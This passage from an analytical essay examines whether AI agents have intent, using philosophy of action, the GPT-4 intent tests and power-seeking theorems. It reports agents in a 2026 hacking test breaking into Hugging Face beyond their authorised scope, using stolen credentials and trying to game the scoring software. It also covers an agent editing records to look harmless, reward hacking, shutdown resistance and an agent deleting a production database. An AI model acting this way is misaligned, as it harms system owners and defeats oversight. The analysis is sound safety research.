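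The verdict also depends on how finely the observer divides up events. In the table, the removal of the files and the loss of the records are separate variables. If one variable stood for both, the agent would have intended the loss as its means of freeing space. Halpern shows this with a version of the trolley problem in which a man on a side track will stop a runaway trolley with his body before it reaches five other people. Someone who diverts the trolley intends the collision, but intends the man's death only if the model uses one variable for both. Halpern thinks a single variable is right for a person who can't imagine the collision without the death. The right choice for the disk agent likewise depends on whether it distinguishes deleting files from depriving somebody of them, which a folder listing doesn't show.

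The agent's intention also depends on which alternative we compare its action with. If the alternative was waiting, the agent deleted the folder to get the space. If it could also have moved the folder to another disk, which would have freed the space too, it might have chosen deletion only because that was faster. Halpern accepts that intentions depend on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right.

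Ward and colleagues keep the basic idea but correct a fault in Halpern's definition, which treats the intended result as the best one the agent considers possible, even if the agent can't influence it. Suppose a video app benefits when people keep watching, and benefits most when a user happens to fall asleep with the app running. Under Halpern's definition, the app's algorithm would intend only that accident. Under the corrected definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in its own model of the world. The corrected definition also allows for several reasons at once. If Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, and no single benefit would have been enough, she intends all three, but not side effects such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

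### Testing GPT-4 for intentions

Nobody can directly observe a language model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also propose a purely behavioural test. An observer changes the situation so that an outcome will happen whatever the system does, then checks whether the system acts differently. This resembles the earlier test for goal-directed behaviour, in which the experimenter changed what an agent's actions would achieve.

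Researchers first looked for intent in programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right to collect a coin. A program trained only with the coin at the far end kept running there when the researchers put a coin directly in front of it, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change course.

Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 for intent by changing the prompt. When a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the question added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help. In another exchange, GPT-4 had the goal of getting the user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user mentioned a banana, but kept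 hinting when the user mentioned an apple.

A third case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the request added that the user already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the request named C-4, like a man who runs over a pedestrian without realising that it is the uncle he had planned to kill. Alternatively, the name may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless.

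On either explanation, the added sentence did more than secure an outcome. Any change to a prompt carries this risk, because models also respond to wording that has nothing to do with outcomes. For example, GPT-4.1 strongly preferred a tool described as "actively maintained" to an identical tool without that description. The behavioural test matches the definition based on beliefs and utilities only if the system responds optimally to every change and switches only when it gains by doing so. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to meeting these conditions. The results on tool choice make that doubtful, and a handful of exchanges can't establish it. The test would be more convincing if it used many rewordings of each prompt.

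### Which conditions current agents meet

| Account | Current agents |
|---|---|
| Dennett: ascribing beliefs and desires predicts behaviour | Meet it for many tasks |
| Ward and colleagues: behaviour changes once the outcome is secure | Meet it in demonstrations, with doubts about wording |
| Bratman: a commitment settles deliberation and constrains later plans | Meet it in part, while the plan stays in the context |
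| Anscombe: the agent can answer "why?" and knows what it is doing | Give answers; undecided whether the answers express knowledge of this kind |
| Davidson: a belief and a desire cause the action in the right way | Undecided |

An administrator can better predict what the disk agent will do after "Permission denied" by assuming that it wants free space than by trying to calculate token probabilities. For Dennett, that is enough to say that the agent does want free space. Such predictions fail in odd places, as when a model in a maze went out of its way to collect a useless key. In his paper on personhood, Ward therefore treats agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how robustly a system adapts across different environments to achieve coherent goals.

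A written plan does some of what Bratman expects of an intention. Once "clear the caches next" is in the history, the agent usually does it without reconsidering, and it chooses later steps to fit. But compaction can remove a plan or a limit even when the agent has no reason to give it up. People also forget their resolutions, but they don't routinely replace their memories with a summary in the middle of a task. Ward and colleagues think their definition covers commitment because it applies to a whole policy, which fixes the agent's future decisions. That condition is much weaker than Bratman's, since a thermostat's rule also fixes what it will do later without the thermostat having decided anything.

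Davidson's account is the hardest to apply because it requires evidence about causes inside the network. The rhyming experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku provide a little of this evidence, since a representation of a later word influenced the words leading up to it. They don't show whether such a representation has anything in common with a desire. In the maze study, researchers could detect information about the goal inside the model but couldn't show that it caused the model's moves.

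*AI Narrative Breakdown* denies that AI systems meet such conditions. It says agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, an alternative course of action, a moment of conscious decision, and ultimately responsibility. It holds that current systems have neither intentions nor internal representations. The maze and rhyming experiments make internal representations hard to deny, even if the ones they found were limited. The paper also argues that people set the systems' purposes from outside, but an employee whose manager tells her to clear a disk still intends to clear it. The requirement of a conscious decision is a more serious obstacle, because there is no accepted way to test whether a language model meets it.

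Human-like intent also includes being open to reasons, and people can reason about their own aims by asking whether they should want what they want. Ward knows of no tests of this self-reflection in AI systems, and he finds the evidence on whether they meet the conditions for personhood "surprisingly inconclusive". This is partly because theories of mind disagree about what counts as evidence. On a dispositional theory, a system's tendencies to act can be enough for it to have an intention, but on a representational theory it needs suitable internal states.

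### What OpenAI's agents wrote

What OpenAI's agents wrote while breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026 challenges the view that intent is simply absent. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited chains of thought. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The agents were taking a hacking test in which each had to attack a particular program through one specified weakness. Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents began to look for ways to trick the scoring software, and tried to find information about it on Hugging Face.

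The agents' instructions clearly limited them to the specified weakness. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The investigators also had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

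| Motive found in the reasoning | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring software, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

A few agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and did not take part. Another had a key that could have rebooted or deleted some of Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it that way, though it kept using its other stolen credentials. A third asked the others whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, but dropped the idea after one of them objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get around security.

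The agents also held each other to promises. One had agreed to an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word. The first agent wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, and added, "Yet continuity and fairness says go". It appears to have gone ahead.

If a person had written these notes, hardly anyone would doubt that the break-in was intentional. In the notes, the agents give reasons for their actions, connect means to ends, and treat an earlier commitment as binding. In legal terms, the break-in would have been a means to the agents' goal and so part of their purpose, while any disruption to Hugging Face's other users could have been a side effect.

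Other parts of the evidence are weaker. In their summary, Wijk and colleagues write that agents realised the activity was out of scope and unethical. Their detailed section is less consistent about ethics than about scope. They write in one place that many agents noticed the conduct was unethical, and in another that agents sometimes questioned whether taking part was ethical. The check on whether agents understood that their conduct was unintended covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, and the investigators had no time to inspect the classification of motives in detail.

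Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5% of the agents involved, to search the transcripts. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so they worry that their account may be too charitable. OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, and they paraphrased the others. The two quotations about scope are verbatim, but several of the passages about ethics are paraphrases.

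Nobody ran the test the formal definitions call for, either. If OpenAI had given some agents the scoring software's code and those agents had then left Hugging Face alone, that would have been good evidence that the agents intended the break-in as a means of getting information. Activity fell on July 12, when the attack had turned up little of use, but many of the runs had also ended by then.

### Does the written reasoning cause the action?

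All of this evidence is text that a model wrote before it acted, and the text may not show what caused the action. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In a separate experiment, models learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring almost every time, but in five of six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

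In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati and colleagues describe experiments in which small models were trained to solve mazes from examples with worked steps. The models did about as well when those steps came from unrelated mazes as when they came from the correct ones. The text a model writes before its answer can therefore improve the answer without meaning what it appears to mean.

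Explanations that a model gives afterwards are even weaker evidence. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a model has to pick a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Suppose the software always takes the most probable token up to that point, so that every run reaches the same internal state, and then samples at random when someone asks for the number. The model may answer 7 in one run and 3 in another. No number can have been fixed before the question, although each answer reads like a report of an earlier choice.

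The Hugging Face agents wrote their reasoning before they acted, so it was part of the context that produced the action. Chen and colleagues mainly found omissions, so their results are a good reason not to trust a chain of thought that contains no sign of misconduct, but a weaker reason to dismiss one in which the agent notes, unprompted, that it has no authorisation. But human writing contains many examples of people who acknowledge a rule just before they break it, and a model could reproduce that pattern without the acknowledgement influencing what it does.

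Researchers could test this by returning to the point where an agent wrote that the attack was out of scope, deleting that sentence or replacing it with its opposite, and running the agent many times from there. If the edit made no difference, the sentence probably didn't affect the agent's decision. The refused request to email the dataset's owner comes closest to such a test, because the agent received a message and changed its plan in line with the reason in it. But this was a single case, and nobody knows what the agent would have done without the message.

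The causal question matters more for some kinds of intent than for others. For Davidson, the reason has to cause the action. Knowledge, in the legal sense, requires only that the person was aware of what would follow, even if that awareness made no difference to what they did. If the disk agent writes that somebody may still need the files and then deletes them, the sentence is evidence that the information was available to it, even if it would have deleted them anyway. The transcript can't show whether having information available amounts to being aware of it.

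### Is the model playing a part?

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. The model has learned from text by and about a vast number of people, and it continues the conversation as a suitable character would. When the character says it wants to survive, the words fit the role and needn't express anything the model wants. An agent that writes "We should continue" could be playing a determined hacker, a familiar figure in fiction and on the web. The test had already set up part of that role by asking the agent to attack software.

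The prompt had not asked the agents to go beyond the one specified weakness, but Shkolnikov's point about deception experiments applies here too. A goal that is missing from the prompt isn't necessarily the model's own, which is a reasonable warning against inferring too much from one striking transcript. It is less clear how playing a part differs from having a disposition when training has rewarded the behaviour and the model repeats it across many tasks. An actor wants other things when he is offstage, but a language model may have only other characters to play.

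Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model playing a character who wants to survive could do real damage if it had access to tools such as email. On Dennett's account, it hardly matters whether we attribute the desire to the model or to the character, as long as this predicts the tool calls, but the difference matters a great deal on Davidson's account because the character's supposed desire has to correspond to something that causes those calls.

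Chance is another possible explanation for a single action. The software samples each token, so a run can contain a choice to which the model gave a low probability. Shkolnikov therefore looks at which answer the model scored highest as well as the one it produced. Chance could explain one agent's decision to attack, but not why more than 90% of those on the agents' shared message board during the main phase soon joined in. Each agent could read what the others had written, so their choices were not independent, and imitation is a more plausible explanation than chance. The phrase "peers doing it" fits imitation well.

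### Lessons from research on apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of developers or users, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers were often attached to their animals and reported impressive anecdotes, but later analysis suggested that much of the signing was imitation of the trainers. Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming: it relies too much on anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, lacks a clear theory of what scheming is, and often describes results in terms of what a model wants or believes.

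Some of this criticism does not apply to the Hugging Face investigation. Nobody staged the break-in to see whether the agents would do it, and the evidence includes what they did as well as what they wrote. But most of it still applies to any conclusion about the agents' intentions. The investigators selected telling excerpts from a huge amount of text and had no control condition. They also used a model to interpret other models, somewhat as the ape researchers relied on the trainers to interpret the signs.

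People also have to infer each other's intent. Courts do this from conduct and statements, even though people's explanations of their own behaviour are often wrong. The inference works tolerably well because people are built alike, and because each of us knows from our own case how a reason can lead to an action. We can't rely on either with a language model. A model that learned from human explanations will produce similar ones whether or not anything similar is happening inside it.

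## Why harm does not depend on intent

If the agent deletes "old_exports", the accounts department loses its records whatever did or didn't go on inside the model. Nobody can yet establish whether a language model has human-like intent, so it would help if people could assess the risk without settling that question. A short argument supports doing so:

1. What an action does depends on the command and the permissions behind it, not on the state of mind that produced it.
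2. Instructions and permissions always leave some limits unstated.
3. A system that selects actions for progress on the task will sometimes cross an unstated limit when that helps.
4. Such selection needs goal-directedness, not human-like intent.

Hence agents can cause loss without human-like intent.

Deleting a folder on a server illustrates Premise 1. When a program tries to delete the folder, the operating system checks whether the account running the program has permission, but it can't check why the folder is being deleted. The same command has the same result whether it comes from a tired administrator, an employee with a grudge or an agent, provided their accounts have the same permissions.

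The conclusion is that harm can occur without intent, not how often it does. The argument also needs a further premise, that some unstated limits protect something valuable. People leave some limits unstated because they are trivial, such as an office's habits for naming files, and an agent that ignores these does little damage. But people also leave out limits that seem too obvious to mention, and these can matter a great deal.

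Banks already count losses regardless of motive. The Basel framework, the international standard for how much capital banks must hold, defines operational risk in its chapter *Operational Risk* as the chance of a loss caused by inadequate or failed procedures, staff or systems within the bank, or by an outside event. A clerk who types an extra zero and a clerk who steals the same amount both cause operational losses. Basel puts fraud and processing errors in separate categories, which is sensible because banks prevent them in different ways, but both count towards the total. The loss of the accounts department's records would also fit the definition, whatever the agent intended.

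### Unstated limits

In 1987, Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores imagined someone asking whether there was any water in the refrigerator and being told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) use this exchange in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* to show that every request leaves out most of its conditions. People usually manage anyway, because a reasonable person can guess the missing conditions or knows when to ask.

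In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) compared automatic machines to the literal-minded magic of folk tales and ghost stories. In one story he retells, a man wishes for £200, and his son's employer sends him that amount after machinery kills the son. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory set to maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too fast or too irrevocably for anyone to intervene, people must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This concern can apply to language model agents, since a delete command can finish in seconds.

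Schneier and Raghavan compare AI agents to genies and describe two ways a request can go wrong. An agent may take the words literally and deliver something useless, like a coffee plantation for someone who wanted a cup of coffee. Or it may deliver what the user wanted but do damage on the way. An agent asked for a concert ticket, for example, might pose as millions of buyers and crowd out everyone else. Deleting "old_exports" would be a failure of the second kind, because the backup would run as the administrator wanted. Schneier and Raghavan exclude prompt injection and plain errors, such as reporting the wrong quarter's figures, from their account.

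Networking Nerd's *AI Isn’t a Genie, It’s an Intern* objects to the genie comparison because the tale is itself about intent, since the genie understands the wish and looks for a way to spoil it. That is true of many such tales, although Schneier (2026), in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, states that "Malicious intent is not required." The enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which Wiener also mentions, is a better comparison. It keeps carrying water because nobody has stopped it, without any malice towards the apprentice.

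The word "always" in premise 2 is too strong. A general rule can cover countless cases, so the number of possible actions doesn't by itself prove that a limit is missing. "Delete nothing without asking" would protect "old_exports" from deletion. But it would also stop the agent from clearing caches the administrator would probably be glad to have cleared, and it doesn't cover overwriting a file or moving it somewhere its owner won't find it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with legislation, which people with enough at stake can usually find a way around. When a tool is narrow, permissions can close the gap. An agent that can only clear three named caches has hardly any unstated limits to cross. Premise 2 is therefore reliable for agents with general tools such as a shell, but may be false for agents without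 them.

How often an agent crosses these limits depends on how well the model fills in what the user left out. Schneier and Raghavan write in *AIs as Modern Genies* that AI can't yet grasp the unstated context of a request. This seems too pessimistic, because models learn from human text and already avoid many absurd readings. A current agent asked to free disk space probably wouldn't delete the company's main database. Schneier (2026) predicts in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* that agents will get better at avoiding such behaviour, as they have at resisting prompt injection. They would then cross these limits less often, but premise 3 only requires that they sometimes do.

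### Specification gaming

Specification gaming means meeting the stated measure of a task in a way its author did not want. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game. OpenAI rewarded the program for its score in the game, which came from hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but the program's score was on average about 20% higher than that of human players.

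In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Their main example is a cleaning robot. If its reward covers only how quickly it moves a box, it may knock over a vase in its way as a side effect. They explain that an objective that mentions only one aspect of the environment implicitly treats everything else as unimportant. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may shut off its camera and earn the reward without cleaning.

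The disk agent could fail in either way. If it deletes "old_exports", the backup runs, but the records are lost as a side effect. If it changes the settings to skip the databases, the backup may finish and report success while saving almost nothing of value. Nobody has told the agent not to do that, and a harness that checks only for the word "completed" would count the run as a success.

A little notation shows when the stated measure leads an agent astray. Let S(a) be the score that action a earns on the stated measure, and C(a) its cost in everything the measure leaves out. Then:

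```
the agent selects the action with the highest    S(a)
its owner wants the action with the highest      S(a) − C(a)
```

The action that scores highest is often one that causes harm the score leaves out. People seldom forbid things that nobody would gain by doing. Rules about expenses, queues and other people's files exist because breaking them often benefits the person who does it, so a thorough search for high scores tends to turn up forbidden actions. An agent that considers more options is therefore more likely to pick a harmful one, which would not be the case if harm and score were unrelated. Goodhart's law, a related idea from economics, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

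A system can learn the wrong goal even when the measure used to train it is correct. Bengio and colleagues also discuss goal misgeneralisation, in which a system behaves well throughout training but has learned a different goal from the one its developers intended, as with the CoinRun program that ran past the coin.

### Instrumental subgoals

An instrumental subgoal is something a system pursues because it helps with another goal. For the disk agent, free space is an instrumental subgoal, since the administrator wants space only so that the backup can run. If the agent then gets the message "Permission denied", getting administrator rights may become another.

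Some instrumental subgoals would help with almost any goal, so a system can pursue them without fearing death or being hostile to people. Omohundro (2008) gives the example of a chess-playing robot which, unless its designers take special care, will resist being turned off, copy itself to other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explains that the robot can't play chess when it is off, that extra resources let it play more, and that it treats any barrier somebody puts up as another problem to solve. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot would also resist learning checkers, because it would then spend less time on chess. An article in Scientific American makes the same point about shutdown using a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it if somebody switches it off.

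Omohundro assumes a powerful system that can foresee the effects of its own shutdown. He expects such systems to develop consistent preferences because inconsistent ones are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, wasting money. That gives a system a reason to become consistent if it can examine and change itself, but current agents are not known to examine and change themselves much.

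Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) rejects Omohundro's argument entirely. One reason to agree, in the case of an ordinary chess program, is that it can only make chess moves, so it can't steal a computer however useful that would be. An agent with shell access isn't limited in this way. But if its task ends at 02:00, it has little use for a resource that would only be useful next month. Omohundro's argument is most plausible for short-term subgoals, such as getting the permissions or information that the current task requires.

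### The power-seeking theorems

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this idea into mathematics in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021). They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

```
POWER(s)  =  (1 − γ)/γ · E_R[ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]
```

Here V*_R(s) is the highest total reward the agent could expect when starting from s, with later rewards discounted by γ. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets the reward for its current state whatever it does next, and the factor in front only adjusts the scale. A state has high power if it leaves open good options for many different goals.

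A simplified case shows why optimal agents often prefer such states. Suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up. If someone switches it off, it ends in one particular state, and if it stays on, it can choose among n others. Suppose also that the value of each final state is an independent random draw from the same distribution. Each of the n + 1 states is then equally likely to be the best, so:

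```
P(the best policy avoids being switched off)  =  n / (n + 1)
```

With four other states, the probability that the reward function favours staying on is 80%, and with 99 it is 99%. The theorems are more general and don't require rewards to be drawn independently. They use symmetries in the environment to show that swapping a reward function's values between states gives at least as many versions that favour staying on as favour being switched off.

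So keeping options open helps with a wide range of goals, but this doesn't show that a trained agent will do it. The theorems concern optimal policies in a known environment, whereas a language model on a real server doesn't act optimally or fully know its environment. Developers also don't choose rewards at random, and could reward an agent for stopping when told. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to many decision-makers that aren't optimal, but only if they are about as easy to direct towards one outcome as another. Turner also argued that year that training with rewards doesn't generally produce a network that pursues reward.

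"Power" is also a broad term here, since keeping a door unlocked can count as having it. The theorems make Omohundro's reasoning more precise, but they don't predict what any particular agent will do. The argument about unintended loss requires only that crossing some limit helps with some task, as deleting the folder does at step 7, so it doesn't depend on the theorems.

### Scoring the choice at step 7

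Suppose a completed backup is worth 1. If the agent messages the administrator and waits, it has a 30% chance of an answer in time, so waiting is worth 0.3. If it deletes the "old_exports" folder, the backup will almost certainly run, so deletion is worth 0.95 and the agent chooses it.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the folder is the only copy of its contents, and that losing it would cost 50 times what the backup is worth:

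```
value of deleting   =  0.95 − 0.10·50  =  −4.05
value of waiting    =  0.3
```

Waiting is now much better. If p is the chance that the folder is the only copy, the two options are equally good when:

```
0.95 − 50·p  =  0.3
p            =  0.65 / 50  =  0.013
```

The agent should wait if the chance is above 1.3%, or about 1 in 77. The listing at step 6 gives it no good reason to think the chance is lower than that.

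| Chance that it is the only copy | Value of deleting | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.3 | Delete |
| 1% | 0.45 | 0.3 | Delete |
| 1.3% | 0.30 | 0.3 | Equal |
| 5% | −1.55 | 0.3 | Wait |
| 10% | −4.05 | 0.3 | Wait |

The loss of 50 is an invented figure, and the threshold depends on it. If the loss were only 5, deletion would be the better choice up to a 13% chance of loss. But the agent can go wrong without unusual numbers. If it doesn't consider the possible loss, it deletes the folder even when the true chance of loss is 10%. It also deletes the folder if it considers the loss but estimates the chance at 0.5%, because deletion then seems to be worth 0.70.

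The omission also affects what the agent checks. Suppose a check that took no time or effort could tell it for certain whether there was another copy. It could then delete the folder in the 90% of cases where that is safe and wait in the other 10%, which is worth 0.9·0.95 + 0.1·0.3 = 0.885 on average, nearly three times as much as always waiting. An agent whose score leaves out the possible loss would make the same choice whatever the check showed, so it has no reason to check, even though skipping the check may look careless.

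A language model doesn't normally do these sums before it writes a command, but training can give it the preference they describe without any calculation. If practice tasks give a reward of 1 whenever the backup runs, attempts that delete the folder average 0.95 and attempts that wait average 0.3, so reinforcement learning makes deletion more likely. The practice environment doesn't include anyone who needs the records three weeks later unless its designers add such a person.

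### Whether the selection already counts as intent

One could reject premise 4 by arguing that intending means choosing an action because it leads to a goal. The disk agent may well intend to free space under Dennett's account or the behavioural definition that Ward and colleagues propose, so those who accept either can't say it has no intentions.

The accounts department can lose its records without anyone intending the loss. An agent whose score leaves out the records would delete the folder whether or not the department had another copy, so the loss plays no part in its choice. Under the formal test in the discussion of intent, the loss is therefore a side effect. The agent's intention to free space, if it has one, is no more harmful than the administrator's.

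The reply fails when the harm is the means to the agent's goal. If an agent stops a colleague's program because it needs the memory, interrupting the colleague's work may be how it reaches its goal. Weaker accounts of intention would count that interruption as intended, which seems reasonable. Some harm by agents may therefore be intentional in a thin sense, but other harm is still unintended.

### Human design as the cause

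*AI Narrative Breakdown* attributes the behaviour of AI systems to design decisions. It adds that manufacturers and operators modify systems that don't serve their purpose, and takes this as further evidence that the systems are tools. It argues that talk of independent agents distracts from the companies and authorities that deploy these systems.

In 1960, Wiener argued against the common assumption that machines can produce only what people put into them and so always remain open to human correction. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned from its games and could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He accepted that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but they might do so long after it had finished, when their criticism would come too late.

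Even if every loss goes back to human design, that doesn't conflict with the argument, because a design can cause a loss that its designers never intended. The administrator gave the agent a shell because a narrow tool couldn't have found the 30 GB folder. The developer rewarded finished tasks because those are easy to check. Neither of them meant to destroy the records.

The objection is stronger when the question is who should be held responsible for the loss. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for it. This situation rarely arises with current agents, because their weights normally stay fixed during use and people choose their tools and permissions, so someone can still be at fault for an unintended loss.

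### Agents and ordinary faults

Premise 1 applies to agents, but it also applies to a corroded pipe, which can flood a records room without any intent. The argument isn't very interesting if it shows only that agents, like pipes, can cause harm without intent.

A corroded pipe is broken, whereas the agent that deletes the folder is doing what its score favours. Schneier and Raghavan observe that software usually fails by freezing or crashing, while agents increasingly fail by carrying on in a direction nobody wanted. But accidents without a broken part also happen in other systems. The engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that they can result from components that each work as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Most likely, the shock of its legs unfolding produced a signal that its software treated as a landing, so the software shut down the engines while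 the craft was still in the air.

The more important difference is that an agent's harmful actions are not random with respect to its goal. Suppose there are 50 routes to a protected folder, and each has an independent 1% chance of having been left open by mistake. A random fault that leads down one route gets through 1% of the time. An agent that tries all 50 gets through with probability

```
1 − 0.99^50  ≈  0.39
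```

or about 39%. Few agents would find every route, and most tasks don't give them a reason to try. But the example shows why a safety estimate for random faults can be far too low for a system that searches. A corroded pipe also won't switch to another pipe after somebody repairs it, while a persistent agent may try a different command as soon as one fails.

The objection is therefore right that harm without intent is nothing new. But agents add the selection described in premise 3, so the argument should include goal-directedness, though not human-like intent.

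### Two identical logs

Suppose two companies each use an agent to make room for a nightly backup, and both logs end the same way:

```
23:41   du -sh old_exports     30G
23:42   rm -r old_exports
23:43   df -h                  45G free
```

Suppose AI agents at two companies delete identical sets of accounting records. One agent ignored the possibility that somebody needed the files, while the other was trained by its developer to destroy accounting records whenever it has a plausible excuse. Whatever the agents intended, both companies lose the same files and need the same work to restore them, if they can restore them at all.

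*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) builds an ethical theory, which it calls "mind-less morality", around cases where an observer can leave mental states aside. The observer chooses which features of a system to look at and sets a threshold on them. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and morally evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is that no file may disappear unless a second copy exists, both agents are evil. The theory separates evil in this sense from responsibility, though the word seems odd for an agent that made a mistake. The threshold is useful because a program can check it without interpreting motives.

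The logs also can't help an investigator tell the two agents apart. By Bayes' rule:

```
odds of sabotage     odds of sabotage       P(log | saboteur)
after the log    =   before the log    ×   -------------------

P(log | mistaken agent)
```

If both agents were equally likely to produce this log, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. An investigator who thought there was 1 chance in 1,000 of sabotage should still think so.

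The agents would behave differently in other circumstances, though.

| Change | Mistaken agent | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| The disk already has enough space | Leaves the folder alone | Looks for another excuse to delete it |
| A note says that this is the only copy | Asks the administrator | Has more reason to delete it |
| Someone reviews every command | Behaves as before | Waits until the reviews stop |
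| The company restores the files | Does nothing further | May look for the second copy |

An investigator can learn more about intent from one log of a new situation than from any number of copies of the old log. Suppose the investigator restores the folder and runs the agent again with plenty of free space. If a saboteur would delete the folder in 90% of such tests and a mistaken agent in 1%, a deletion multiplies the odds of sabotage by 90, raising its probability from 0.1% to about 8%.

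The table also supports the most serious objection, which is that intent matters because a system that conceals its actions and adapts to controls is more dangerous than one that makes mistakes. Both agents cause the same first loss, but the mistaken agent will probably stop once somebody tells it about the records, while the saboteur may cause further losses for months. Estimates of future risk should account for this difference.

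Concealment and adaptation don't require human-like intent either. If a reviewer rejects suspicious changes to a program, making a change look innocent can become an instrumental subgoal. Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after someone questioned its code in public. *AI Narrative Breakdown* argues that AI systems can't lie or con anyone, because lying requires knowing the truth and deliberately departing from it. That may be the right way to use the word "lie", but a reviewer who relies on an altered record will still reach the wrong conclusion.

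To predict what an agent will do, people need to know what its behaviour is directed at and whether that behaviour changes when somebody is watching. They can test both by varying the circumstances, as researchers do when testing for goal-directedness. If anyone found evidence of human-like intent, it would matter mainly because it would suggest that the agent might adapt in ways the tests had missed.

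### What survives

Premise 1 holds for any single command, but a series of commands also depends on what the agent is pursuing, as the saboteur example shows. Premise 2 needs to be limited to agents with broad tools or loosely worded tasks. Premise 3 holds as a claim about what sometimes happens, but the premises don't establish how often. Premise 4 holds for intent in the full human sense. If "intent" is used in a weaker sense, the conclusion has to be that an agent can cause a loss it didn't intend.

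That is enough for the administrator to act on. Telling the agent that the folder is the only copy would stop a mistaken agent but might encourage a saboteur. Removing the agent's permission to delete the folder would block that night's command in both cases, though a saboteur might later look for another way.

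## What the incidents and experiments show

If the argument about unintended harm is right, an agent with shell access or credentials will sometimes cross a limit that its user took for granted. Companies, governments and researchers made many such cases public in 2025 and 2026. In some, an agent acted on a false belief about what its command would do. In others, it got past an obstacle in a way nobody had approved. In the largest case, hundreds of agents worked together to break a limit stated in their instructions.

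### A deletion that took nine seconds

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had meant the agent to do routine work in a test environment. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match, tried to fix the problem, and sent one request to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. That volume held both the live data and Railway's backups of it, so both were deleted. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

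TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* points out that the agent had access to the live systems, although its task concerned only the test environment. By Crane's account, it used an access token that somebody had created for managing web domains but that also authorised deletions. Railway's software carried out the request without asking for confirmation. Users could undo a deletion made through Railway's dashboard within 48 hours, but a deletion requested by a program was immediate. Railway has since recovered the data and extended the 48-hour window to requests from programs. If that window had been in place at the time, the agent's mistake would have done PocketOS far less harm.

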